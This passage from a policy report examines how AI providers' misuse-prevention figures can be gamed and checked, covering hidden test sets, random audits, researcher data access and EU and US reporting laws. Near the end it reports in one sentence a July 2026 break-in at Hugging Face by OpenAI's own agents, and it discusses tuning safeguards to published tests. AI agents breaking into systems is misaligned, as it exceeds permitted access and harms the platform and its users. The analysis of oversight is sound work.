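The number of successful appeals is a weak check on the number of bans, because a provider can reduce it by making appeals harder. The couple whose English-teaching business lost its Meta accounts received an automated rejection that ruled out another review, so their case would not have counted as a successful appeal. A review of a random sample of bans would be much harder to manipulate.

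A provider could also do well on wrongful bans by banning almost nobody. Meta's internal documents show that it banned advertisers only if its software put the probability that they were committing fraud at 95 per cent or more. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices for advertisements instead. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports fell in tests. But such a high threshold can keep wrongful bans rare while letting many probable scammers continue, so the pair also needs an estimate of the misuse the provider missed.

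Adding more measures does not entirely prevent gaming. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which people respond to incentives that leave out important parts of their job. In that model, serious distortion occurs whether the incentives rely on a few good measures or many poor ones. For AI providers, the part left out is usually harm to people who are not customers, which no pair of figures from the provider's own records can measure.

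### Tests the company can't prepare for

Unannounced tests prevent a provider from preparing. In 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought advertising accounts through resellers of Meta's services. He told the resellers he did not intend to follow Meta's rules, and none refused him. He then placed advertisements about improbably large investment returns, and Meta's systems began approving them within 20 minutes. In four days the advertisements attracted well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen enquiries. He told the people who wrote to him that he was a reporter.

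The test cost a few hundred dollars and covered both Meta's software and the resellers, which a test run with Meta's cooperation might have missed. But Horwitz had lawyers clear the wording so that he would not commit a crime. His advertisements were therefore milder than many real scams, and even a stricter filter might have been right to let them through. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with spyware faces similar legal limits, and the provider's staff may waste time investigating the tester.

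Hidden test sets can reveal whether a provider has tuned its safeguards to a published test. Suppose evaluators write 400 requests of similar difficulty, randomly choose 200 to publish, and keep the rest secret. If attacks succeed on 2 per cent of the published requests and 20 per cent of the hidden ones, the gap is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. That is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the provider has probably fixed the published requests without fixing the underlying weakness.

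Hidden test requests don't stay secret, because a provider can log every request that reaches its service. After one round of testing, its staff could find the test requests and train against them. Evaluators would have to replace at least part of the set for each round, which is expensive and makes results from different years harder to compare. They could reuse a few requests to check whether the new set is harder than the old one, but those requests would gradually become less useful.

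### Fixed definitions and independent checks

Fixed definitions prevent a provider from improving a number by changing what it counts, but they go out of date. A definition of fraud from 2023 might leave out a scam that an AI agent carries out without a human typing any messages. A provider can change its definition and still allow comparisons if it publishes figures under both the old and new definitions for a year. Suppose it reports 10 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations one year and, after narrowing its definition, 6 the next. If the old definition would have given 11, misuse rose slightly, but readers who saw only the headline figures would think it had fallen by 40 per cent.

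Random audits are the most direct remedy for falsification. If 5 per cent of a provider's records are false, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor must choose the records, because a provider could leave out the false ones. One drawback is that audits reduce customers' privacy, since checking whether a ban was justified means reading the customer's conversations.

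If staff close hard cases early but record the closures accurately, an audit of the records won't reveal the problem. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from assurance, which also examines how people produced the results. An auditor might recount the closed alerts, while someone doing an assurance review would also ask the staff who review alerts which ones they find difficult and what happens to them. Bevan and Hood favour face-to-face inspection for a similar reason, citing research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from staff.

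Kim and colleagues tried their method on two tools, one that tags documents at a large company and one that a public agency uses to allocate housing help. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method can identify problems, but they did not test it on misuse prevention or try to show that better processes cause better outcomes. Few AI companies promise even an internal version of such checks. Seven of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for internal audit.

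Who the checkers answer to also matters. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. An auditor that wants an AI company to hire it again has a similar but weaker incentive to tolerate gaming. A public body could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company, although a government that has praised the company's safeguards may also not want to hear that they don't work.

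Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify AI systems based on their real-world outcomes, which they distinguish from outputs such as refusal rates and red-team results. Certification could reward providers whose prevention works, which ban counts can't do reliably. But to certify misuse prevention, these bodies would need outcome data that almost nobody has. Without it, they might end up certifying good procedures instead of good outcomes.

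### Researcher access and the risk of helping attackers

Independent researchers can investigate questions that a company would prefer to avoid, but only if they can get data. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*, the European Commission said that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made it burdensome for researchers to request public data. TikTok argued that relaxing its data protections for researchers could conflict with EU privacy law. That concern is stronger for chatbots, because most of what people write to them is private. Removing names would help, but a conversation about someone's illness or marriage can still identify them.

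Published detail can also help misusers. If a provider reveals that its software flags any account that sends 500 near-identical messages, a scammer can avoid the flag by sending 499. Bevan and Hood discuss the extreme case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. An analysis of old records showed that statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would have kept the number of deaths below it, and the monitoring would have put innocent doctors under suspicion.

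One option is to publish how monitoring works in general and, afterwards, what it found, while keeping some details unpredictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it. An AI provider could publish its definitions and error rates, disclose exact thresholds only to auditors, and describe a jailbreak after fixing it. This would keep most of what attackers want to know secret while giving the public most of what it needs to judge the results.

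According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it. Voluntary reporting therefore puts open companies at a commercial disadvantage to silent ones. A legal duty to report that applied to both would reduce this disadvantage.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, pay for independent audits, publish transparency reports and give researchers access to data. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on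 31 August 2026, and the extra duties will apply by January 2027.

It is uncertain how much misuse these duties will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. A scammer can ask ChatGPT for a fake bank message without using search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the question is open. If that argument succeeds, approved researchers could request data to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would reveal little about private conversations.

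The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the developers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them, and signing is voluntary. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The act also counts deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents.

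Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

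California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could break. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The threshold for misuse is very high, since the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

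| Law | Mostly commitments and efforts | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, audits, transparency reports | None directly, but researchers could produce some from the data they obtain |
| AI Act and its code | Safety frameworks, model reports | Reports of serious incidents, which go to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports on new models | Reports of critical safety incidents, mostly of catastrophic harm |
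| RAISE Act | Published frameworks | Reports of safety incidents, from 2027 |

Incident reporting is the only duty in these laws that directly produces outcome data, and it covers a small part of misuse. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer is unlikely to appear in any report. A dissident's arrest might count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it violated her fundamental rights, but the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU's rules covered the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents but may not cover future incidents.

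Providers can game these duties in the same way as a complaint count. A provider can report only the incidents it knows about, so one that investigates its customers thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't look. Regulators could reduce the incentive not to look by being more lenient about incidents the provider found itself than about those a journalist or victim found first, and by publishing how many of each kind they receive.
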